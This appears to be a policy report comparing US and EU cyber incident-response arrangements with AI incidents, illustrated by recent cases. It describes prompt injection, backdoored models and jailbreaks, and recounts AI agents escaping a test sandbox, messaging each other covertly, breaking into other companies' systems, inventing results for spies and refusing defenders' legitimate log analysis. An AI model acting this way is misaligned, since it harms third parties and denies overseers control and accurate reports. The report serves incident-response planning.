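# Whether cyber crisis arrangements suit AI incidents

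## What are cyber crisis arrangements, and how do they work?

Cyber crisis arrangements are the plans, bodies, laws and habits by which organisations and states respond to cyber incidents. They range from a company's technicians following a checklist to governments coordinating across ministries and borders. The people involved have years of practice against ransomware gangs and foreign intelligence services. Governments now have to decide whether to respond in the same way when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the harm, and the answer depends a good deal on what the arrangements were designed to do.

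### Incidents and the people who handle them

Security specialists judge the security of a computer system by three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it, and availability means that the system works when needed. In a hospital, a leaked patient file is a loss of confidentiality, a changed blood type is a loss of integrity, and a frozen appointments system is a loss of availability. A cyber incident is an event that compromises or threatens any of these properties.

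Official definitions of an incident differ on borderline cases. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), take their definition from US federal law. It covers events that endanger security properties "without lawful authority", as well as breaches of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), or PPD-41, has no clause about policy breaches, but it covers physical infrastructure that computers control and weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. In the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), an incident is an event "compromising" data or services, so a threat alone does not qualify. An event that breaks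 an organisation's usage rules but leaves every security property intact therefore fits NIST's definition but not the EU's.

A response team is the group of specialists who detect, contain and investigate incidents. Many are called CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams) or CERTs. Some organisations employ their own team, others hire one or call on a parent company, and many combine these options. The team also needs lawyers, press officers, the engineers who run the systems and the managers who own the data. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that leadership may keep that decision for itself when critical services are involved.

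### The response cycle

The 2012 edition of the guide set out a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The April 2025 edition replaces this loop with six functions that run continuously, because incidents were once rare and over in a day or two, but are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from.

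Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not anything is wrong. Under Govern, leaders set policy and assign authority. Under Identify, staff keep inventories of machines, software and data, and work out which matter most. Under Protect, they restrict access, keep logs, and make and test backups.

Under Detect, an organisation monitors its systems. Software filters a large volume of events down to a number that people can read, and analysts compare the remaining events with intelligence about known attackers. Someone declares an incident once the evidence meets criteria that the organisation set beforehand.

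The Respond function begins with triage. Handlers check that the reported incident is real, estimate its severity, sort it by type (data breach, ransomware, account takeover) and rank it against their other incidents. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents simply in the order they arrive. Handlers also reconstruct the sequence of events, look for the root cause and preserve evidence in case of a prosecution. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by isolating an infected machine. The team can let software do some of this automatically or authorise an internet provider to do it for them. Eradication involves removing malware, disabling hijacked accounts and fixing the flaw that let the attackers in.

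Cutting attackers off at once limits the damage, but watching them for a while may show how they got in and where else they are. The guide allows responders to watch them only after consulting lawyers, because an attacker under observation can still break into other systems.

Recover means restoring normal operations. Staff check the backups for tampering before using them, and rebuild or clean the affected systems. They then bring essential services back in the right order and confirm with each system's owner that it works. They may have to replace hardware if the intruder is very capable and some of its methods remain unknown. The organisation declares recovery finished once the criteria it has already set are met, and writes a report on what happened. It applies lessons to all six functions as it learns them, without waiting for the report.

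### National coordination in the United States

Most incidents are handled entirely within this cycle. For those that could harm the country, PPD-41 divides the federal response into lines of effort that run at the same time, each with a lead agency.

Threat response means investigating the attack, collecting evidence, attributing the attack and disrupting the attacker. The Department of Justice leads it through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a joint task force. Asset response means giving the victim technical help and looking for others with the same weakness. The White House assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does the work. In October 2026, CISA was "still recovering from major workforce cuts", according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). Intelligence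 support, under the Director of National Intelligence, builds a shared understanding of the threat.

The remaining line, affected entity response, is the victim's own effort to keep operating, talk to customers and meet its legal duties. A federal agency that suffers an incident leads this effort itself. If the victim is a private company, the government typically stays out but keeps itself informed.

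When an incident is "significant", meaning likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few other national interests, the agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for that one incident. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee on cyber policy. Two or more of the agencies on that committee can also request one. The agencies must form one if the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the nation. The group includes the lead agencies and the agency responsible for the affected sector, and private companies can join where that helps.

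The group coordinates agencies but does not command them, and each agency keeps its own powers and staff. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* lets the agency that owns a federal system decide when to switch it back on after an outage, while everyone else may only make recommendations. The group dissolves once the response no longer needs multiple agencies, and a review of its work is due within 30 days.

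The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into working procedure. The plan first came out in 2016, according to CISA's page on *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, and CISA is now responsible for updating it. CISA (2023) scheduled a new version for the end of 2024, but that December it released a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024). Comments closed on 14 February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in November 2026, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, so the 2016 plan had not yet been replaced.

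The directive and the plan both rely on the Cyber Incident Severity Schema to rank incidents. The table follows Matthews for the lower levels and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) for the upper ones, and its last column comes from the draft plan.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Effect on the federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Below the plan's threshold |
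| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Below the plan's threshold |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | The plan starts to apply, in part |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on health, safety, security or the economy | "Significant": normally the full plan, perhaps a Coordination Group |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on the same interests | As at level 3 |
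| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, the stability of government or American lives | As at level 3 |

Rating an incident on the scale is a matter of judgement. Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group agree on a level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they cannot agree. The draft covers only the cyber part of an emergency. If a cyberattack on a power company leaves a city without heating, the response to the cold falls under other federal emergency plans.

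### The European Union's three levels

In the EU, member states have primary responsibility for managing cyber crises, and EU-level arrangements serve largely to pass information between them and upward. The European Commission drew up the first Cyber Blueprint in 2017 after incidents such as WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware outbreak, but the member states never formally adopted it, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025). They adopted its successor, a non-binding recommendation, on 6 June 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, welcomed it in *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* (2025), partly because it clarifies how the "high number of actors now involved" should work together.

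The technical level consists of the national response teams, joined in the CSIRTs network, and CERT-EU, which serves the Union's own institutions. They exchange details of the attack and look for a fix. The operational level consists of EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities for cyber crisis management. Its members assess the wider consequences, propose measures and explain technical findings to politicians. The Commission participates as a full member when a large incident threatens essential services and as an observer otherwise. ENISA provides the secretariat for both networks. The political level consists of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, supported by the Commission and the High Representative, who runs the Union's foreign policy.

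An incident's size determines its level. The Council of the European Union calls an incident "significant" if it can cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation concerned, or considerable damage to other people. An incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. A "cyber crisis" is a large-scale incident that stops the single market from functioning properly or puts public safety at serious risk in several countries.

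Escalation between levels is fairly loose in practice. The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale, but each network decides for itself whether to activate. EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council. If the incident spreads across sectors, the member state holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, the EU's procedure for emergencies of every kind, either to share information or in full, with crisis meetings. The EU does not yet have a counterpart to the American colour scale, but the Blueprint gives EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on common severity levels.

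The binding deadlines are in a separate law, Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2), which covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 23 requires an organisation to send an early warning to its national response team or authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the organisation must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. It must send a final report within one month of that notification. If the incident is still ongoing by then, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within one month of finishing its handling of the incident.

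### A hospital group against the clock

In a hypothetical case, a group runs nine hospitals in Belgium and, through a subsidiary, two more in a neighbouring member state.

At 02:40 on a Tuesday, monitoring software detects an administrator's account encrypting scans on a server while the administrator is asleep at home. The software automatically isolates the server, as security staff had configured it to do, and alerts the incident handler on call. She finds the same account active on forty other machines and declares an incident at 03:10. She can cut off those machines herself but not the patient records, so she wakes the chief executive, who orders the records switched off at 03:30. Wards switch to paper and the emergency departments divert ambulances. At 04:00 a ransom demand appears on the screens. The incident is now clearly significant, and the time limit for reporting it under NIS2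 is running.

The group must send its early warning to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, by 04:00 on Wednesday. In it, the group reports a suspected crime with effects across the border, and the subsidiary warns the authority in its own country. The group has also called the police and an outside response firm. The handlers find that the intruders used a stolen password to get in through a supplier's remote-access account. With operations cancelled, the handlers close the account at once rather than watch the intruders for a day, which might have taught them more. They also reset every password and search for hidden ways back in.

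The 72-hour notification is due by 04:00 on Friday. It contains the first proper estimate of the damage and lists technical traces that other hospitals can search for. Because the attackers copied patient files, EU privacy law also requires the group to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

The Belgian team shares those traces with the CSIRTs network, and teams in two other countries find the same supplier's account on their own hospitals' systems, where wards are already closing. The network advises EU-CyCLONe that this looks like a large-scale incident. EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council, and Belgium asks for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private response firms that should be at work within 24 hours of a request. The disruption affects hospital care but not the single market, so the presidency does not activate the general crisis procedure.

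Recovery starts the following Monday. The attackers had been inside for a week before the first alert, so the newest backups are suspect and the staff use a copy from before the break-in. They restore the login system first, then emergency care and the laboratories, and billing last. Each department confirms its records are right before going live. In the fourth week the group declares the incident over, and it sends its final report within a month of Friday's notification.

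An American hospital group would go through the same cycle with different agencies. The FBI would investigate, CISA would offer technical help, and the Department of Health and Human Services would assess what the attack meant for care across the sector. The group would not have to report the attack to CISA, though, because only federal civilian agencies must do that for now (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A planned rule would give critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but it missed its statutory deadline in October 2025 and was still under White House review on 10 November 2026.

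### What the design takes for granted

The hospital case goes smoothly, as far as a ransomware attack can, because it matches what the designers expected.

Cyber crisis arrangements are designed for compromised systems. Their definitions of an incident start from damage to a system's security properties, and their remedies (patching flaws, deleting malware, resetting passwords) all repair computers. NIST's definition is wider because it includes policy breaches, but it comes with the same remedies. Managing harm to people is left to others.

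Cyber crisis arrangements were also designed for incidents in which the system's owner is the victim. Asset response is help offered to the affected organisation. The White House instructs federal responders to "generally defer to affected entities" on telling other companies and the public, and leaves a private victim to manage its own business. This makes sense when the owner is the one losing money and wants the incident over as much as anyone does. The EU counts damage to outsiders when it decides whether an incident is significant, but the organisation whose systems were hit must still report it.

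Cyber crisis arrangements are built mainly for incidents with an attacker, although none of the three definitions strictly requires one and PPD-41 opens by acknowledging malfunction, human error and acts of nature. All seven examples of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give begin with an attacker's action, and one line of effort in the American system consists of finding and stopping the culprit. The reporting form that CISA introduced in November 2026, as Mascellino describes it, includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. It also uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of adversary behaviour, to describe what happened.

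Last, the designers assumed a known good state, meaning that somebody knows what the system was like when it was sound and has a copy. Recovery means restoring a clean backup or rebuilding to a specification, then testing that the result matches. Even replacing the hardware, which is an extreme remedy, works this way.

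## What is an AI incident, and when is it also a cyber incident?

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Examples include a chatbot persuading a patient not to take insulin, a purchasing program paying a supplier nobody approved, and the theft of a company's model. A hospital's response team would know how to handle the theft. In the other two cases, every computer still works, and there is no intruder to remove and no backup worth restoring. Most official definitions would not count these two as cyber incidents.

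### Harm to people, or damage to systems

The widest official definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so.

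Definitions of a cyber incident are based on the state of a computer, while the OECD defines an AI incident by what happened to people and their surroundings. If an algorithm wrongly refuses thousands of people their disability benefit, that is very likely an AI incident, but it isn't a cyber incident because nobody has leaked, altered or blocked any data. The theft of a model fits the OECD's wording less well, at least until the thief uses the copy.

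Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from regulators and public databases. Most of the policy definitions require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm". The paper also lists other unsettled questions, such as when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether one model's failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many. These questions matter in a response cycle where somebody has to declare an incident open and, later, closed.

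### AI as the object or the subject

The OECD's definition is useful for collecting cases, but it gives little help in deciding whom to call. NIST has tried to draw a distinction that responders could use. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). There, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon proposed two working categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026).

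They called one kind of incident "AI under attack", or an AI cybersecurity incident, in which an adversary compromises the security properties of an AI system. The working definition extends the ordinary cyber one to cover the AI system, any other system it enables or creates, and the information stored on them. Their examples include model theft, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt injection (feeding a model hostile instructions, often hidden in a document or web page). An attacker may also query a model to work out which private records were in its training data, or attack the suppliers and data centres it depends on.

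The other category is AI-induced incidents, in which harm comes from the use or failure of an AI system that has not itself been compromised. Raunak and Cihon divide these into misuse and malfunction. Under misuse they list help with building a biological weapon, a state running hacking operations through several customer accounts, and an attacker using a model's answers to train an uncensored model. Under malfunction they list invented facts, flattery that encourages delusions or self-harm, failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, where a system reaches its assigned goal by means its designers did not want.

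Earlier attempts to classify AI incidents mostly relied on intent. In 2021 In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents. Its slides, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), divide the causes into unintentional and intentional. Discrimination, user error and unauthorised decisions are listed as unintentional, while the intentional examples are all attacks on models. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the same boundary, assigning unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security.

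Misuse does not fit that boundary well. A terrorist who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen acts with intent, yet Raunak and Cihon group the case with hallucinations. This grouping is more practical for responders, because the model has no infection to clean up. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, in which security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders and safety protects outsiders from the AI system.

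However, NIST's categories describe the AI system's role in an incident, not what happened to everyone else. When a state runs hacking operations through a commercial model, the model's developer has an AI-induced incident, while the ministry whose network the hackers enter has an ordinary cyber incident, with stolen passwords and machines to rebuild. Both classifications are correct, and both organisations need to respond.

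### The control incident

An AI agent is a system that can take actions towards a goal by itself, such as running code or sending messages. In the May categories, the item closest to an agent exceeding its orders was reward hacking, listed under malfunctions. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In its November summary of the workshop, NIST added "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction.

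By then the United States had an official term for such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, ten voluntary practices published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term American agencies have started to use for advanced AI.

In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions compromise limits set by the operator. The limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be explicit or implied. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use. It need not affect anyone outside the company, so the definition is broader than the OECD's on this point. For example, an agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it has caused a control incident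 without doing any harm. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a footnote, the agencies compare this with NIST's existing definition of a cyber incident. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cyber incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But the agencies call the two types "not coextensive", because an agent can also exceed its limits outside the cyber domain, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

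In another footnote, the agencies count orders from an "adversarial source" as instructions, even if the operator never gave them. For example, a criminal might hide text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to forward its user's emails, and an agent might do so. The agencies treat a deliberately backdoored model, which someone has altered to misbehave on cue, in the same way. An incident is not a control incident if either of these is its "primary cause".

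The agencies do not argue the point at length, but it is sensible. After a prompt injection, responders have the familiar work of finding the attacker and closing the way in. After an uninstructed action, there is no outsider to find, and the fault lies in the agent or in the limits around it. The word "primary" also allows for mixed cases, such as a hijacked agent that does more than the hijacker wanted.

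Responders may not know at first whether an AI incident is also a cyber incident. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory bit by bit, well before there are any visible effects. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep AI logs for at least six months, which may be too short to catch a slow compromise. They also note that the law does not specify that the logs must record tool use or changes to memory. Without those records, a team could search for an attacker who does not exist, or blame the agent for an attacker's crime.

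### One payment, four causes

The cause of an incident matters a great deal if the arrangements for handling it are designed to deal with a culprit. Yet if a wholesaler's purchasing agent pays €40,000 to a supplier that nobody at the firm has heard of, the bank statement looks the same whatever the cause.

If an outside attacker hid an instruction in an invoice, the intent is plain and the arrangements work much as their designers expected. Police have a crime to investigate, and the threat of prosecution deters some criminals. Attribution is slow but follows known methods. Those methods should carry over well for now because, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to elaborate attacks on the models themselves.

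It does less against states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. This is a familiar gap in deterrence, with AI mainly a new and valuable thing to steal.

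Or perhaps a fraudster used an ordinary chatbot subscription to forge an invoice good enough to pass the checks. There is still a person with criminal intent, but the chatbot's developer, which is neither the culprit nor the victim, now holds the best evidence. It may have the account details, the payment card details and the conversations. If it keeps them and cooperates, attribution could be easier than in most hacking cases. But a careful user can spread the work over several accounts, as in NIST's example of the state hackers, and users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, need no account.

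Deterrence works here roughly as it does for other crimes, except that offenders can also lose their accounts. However, a different part of the police may be responsible for investigating. Fraud detectives handle forged invoices and counter-terrorism officers handle pathogen recipes, and neither would necessarily hear about a case that was reported to a cyber response team.

A third possibility is that the agent misread an old, cancelled order. Nobody intended the outcome, so attribution means finding the fault. Engineers do most of that work, while lawyers, insurers and regulators argue over who pays. Punishment can deter only indirectly, by giving developers and operators a reason to test more carefully. The police usually have no role unless someone was criminally negligent.

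Finally, the agent may have been told to keep the shelves full and use only approved suppliers, but paid the stranger because the approved suppliers had run out of stock. This is a control incident if the sum is large enough to be "significant". The agencies' definition has no test of purpose, so a malfunction in which an agent misreads its instructions might also qualify if it is serious enough.

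The legal question is hardest when an agent breaks into someone else's computer without being told to. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law is based on the assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may have to change the law. A federal appeals court has ruled that an AI agent cannot itself violate hacking law, although its user might (*Ninth Circuit*, Techdirt, 2026). In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), legal experts say that criminal investigations would face an extremely high burden. The attacks it covers were autonomous, and there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks.

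Intent still has some relevance in such cases, but the argument shifts to what the developer knew and what precautions it took. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. This reasoning is closer to that of a negligence suit than a hacking trial.

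The courts have only begun to deal with cyberattacks by AI agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that OpenAI was being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was legally unsettled. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to hold developers liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal hacking law), consumer protection rules or new legislation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law may offer no clear answer.

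Deterrence has to work on the companies, because the threat of prison does not deter software. Attribution could be trivial if the operator notices what its agent has done, reads the logs and contacts the victim. Otherwise it could be very difficult, because the victim sees an intruder with working credentials and may spend weeks trying to trace the attack to a foreign intelligence service.

### Eight examples

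The table sorts eight examples by two tests. An event is "cyber" if it compromises the security properties of any system or information. It is "AI" if the harm comes from the use or malfunction of an AI system that nobody had compromised, which is NIST's AI-induced category. Events that meet both tests are labelled "both". Six of the examples come from Raunak and Cihon, and the payments example comes from the October guidance. This report adds the deepfakes, whose harm fits the OECD's definition as a breach of rights or an injury to health.

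| Example | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights (the trained parameters of a model) | Cyber | The thief breaches the confidentiality of the developer's files. The model itself has done nothing. |
| Poisoned training data | Cyber | Someone alters the data without permission, which is a loss of integrity. |
| Prompt injection | Cyber | An attacker takes over the agent through text that it reads, so the agent is itself a compromised system. |
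| An AI-run intrusion | Both | An uncompromised AI system does the breaking in, and another organisation's network is the target. |
| An agent making unauthorised payments | AI | The agent uses access that its operator gave it, and the account records remain accurate. |
| Help with a biological weapon | AI | The model is working and every system is intact. The danger is to public health. |
| Sexualised deepfakes | AI | The image generator needs no tampering to produce them, and the harm falls on the people they depict. |
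| A chatbot feeding delusions | AI | The fault lies in how the model responds, and the harm is to the user's health. |

An incident can change type or lead to a second incident of a different type. If the thief in the first row uses the stolen model to attack a bank, the attack is a second incident, of the "both" type. If the agent in the fifth row has to steal a manager's password before it can pay, the payment is also a "both" incident.

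The biological weapon case is hard to classify because a user may have to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), which could be called an attack on the model's integrity. NIST's own documents support both classifications. Raunak and Cihon classify help with a bioweapon as misuse, but Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, lists "abuse" among its subjects, alongside data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach. The table follows Raunak and Cihon because resetting passwords or restoring a backup would not undo what the user has learned.

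### Does "violation of security policies" already cover control incidents?

A sceptic could reply that American law needs no new term for these incidents. NIST's definition of a cyber incident, taken from title 44 of the U.S. Code, also covers breaches of an organisation's security policies, and an agent that ignores its operator's limits has surely violated a policy. On this reading, every control incident is already a cyber incident, and so is the wholesaler's rogue payment.

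The objection is partly right. The policy clause does not require damage to data or limit violations to those committed by people. If a federal agency's security policy forbids AI agents to leave a test network and one leaves, the agency has a cyber incident under the existing definition, even if the agent does nothing outside the network.

The claim does not hold in general, mainly because Congress wrote the definition for a subchapter on the information security of federal agencies, and the large AI developers are private companies. They can adopt it voluntarily through NIST's guide, but the law on reporting by critical infrastructure, in title 6 of the U.S. Code, uses a different definition. That definition requires actual jeopardy to information or systems and has no clause about policies. It excludes events that only threatened to do damage, so most near misses would fall outside it.

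The kind of policy also matters. A list of approved suppliers is a business rule, not a security policy, and the October definition includes implicit limits that nobody wrote down. An operator could avoid this problem by copying all its limits for agents into its security policy. But two companies with identical agents and mishaps would then have different kinds of incident if only one of them had done so.

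NIST, NSA and CISA evidently do not accept the sceptic's reading, since they quote the policy clause in full in their footnote and still conclude that the two types of incident differ. Their view deserves some weight because NIST wrote the guide that applies the definition. Their argument is less convincing, because their examples are of agents acting outside the cyber domain, and an agent that moves a robot arm without authorisation could easily also be breaking a security procedure.

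Even where the clause applies, it determines only what to call the event. The wholesaler's response team could investigate the €40,000 payment and find no malware, stolen password or altered record. The team would still have to work out why the agent made the payment and whether it would do so again.

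## How well did cyber response work in recent AI incidents?

Responders have faced such incidents since September 2025, and three are documented well enough to follow step by step. Spies used a commercial model to break into other people's networks, which is close to an ordinary cyberattack. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, with no human attacker. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website, where every computer kept working normally. Cyber arrangements worked well against the spies, covered about half of what the OpenAI case needed, and were of almost no use to the police.

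### Spies using Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

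The spies told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. This deception worked until the attack had gone on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic's account gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took.

Over the next ten days Anthropic's threat intelligence team worked out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with unnamed authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after detection.

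Most of this was ordinary incident handling. The team had to identify the intruders and decide whether to cut them off or keep watching them to learn more. It mostly cut them off, banning accounts one by one during the investigation.

Unusually, Anthropic detected the attacks even though it was neither the attacker nor the target. Like a hosting company that notices a customer launching attacks from a rented server, it could ban the attackers from using Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams, so the victims still had to find and close the ways in. Any victim that had not noticed the intrusion could start only when Anthropic contacted it, and Anthropic has not said how many of the ten days passed before it contacted each one.

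The public report also contains no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could search for on their own systems. Anthropic may have shared these privately, since it says it notified industry partners.

Claude often exaggerated its results during the operation and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. The spies had to check everything, and investigators presumably had extra work too, because the attacker's records listed successes that had never happened.

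### What Hugging Face's defenders knew

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On Saturday 11 July 2026, an intruder began running commands on its production servers. In under 13 hours, it went from one machine to administrator-level access across several server clusters. The intrusion lasted until Monday.

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system connected the signals that exposed the break-in. The defenders closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests a delay of about two days. It lists among its improvements that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend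 may have slowed the defenders.

By Thursday the defenders knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack through thousands of small actions. They did not know which model it ran on, but thought it might be a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. They also referred to an attacker throughout their writing, and had no reason to doubt that there was one.

Hugging Face's team wanted to use AI to read the attack log, which had more than 17,000 entries. The commercial models they tried first refused much of the work because safety filters could not tell a defender studying malicious commands from a criminal writing them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Ordinary response plans don't anticipate such refusals. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight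 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

The log also contained a clue about motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Forlini that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which a ransomware gang would have had little reason to do.

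The extent of the federal government's role is unclear. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but did not name an agency. Reuters reported that the company had told the FBI, but Forlini could not establish whether or when it did, and the FBI declined to comment. Neither the July disclosure nor OpenAI's later technical report mentions CISA, though the agency may still have helped.

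The cyber response worked well. The company evicted a fast and capable intruder and warned its users within days. The harm appears to have been limited. The intruder accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and does not appear to have tampered with the public models. But the defenders could do nothing about the source of the attack, which was still running.

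### What OpenAI's responders missed

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, includes several earlier warnings in its timeline. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages on a shared software server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This presumably seemed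 reasonable because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigating the outage found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and put a rebuilt version into service. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. This response followed Nelson and colleagues' guide closely. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

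The response had repaired the server but not changed the agents. Many of them had tasks that may be impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises in ExploitGym. Most of the later activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. That training took place while the earlier message board was in use. A specialist in model behaviour might have seen that closing one route would not change what these agents tried next. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

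### How two companies found that they had one incident

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. By then, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own machines. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent solved its assigned exercise.

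On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI made the connection public the next day in a statement that called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

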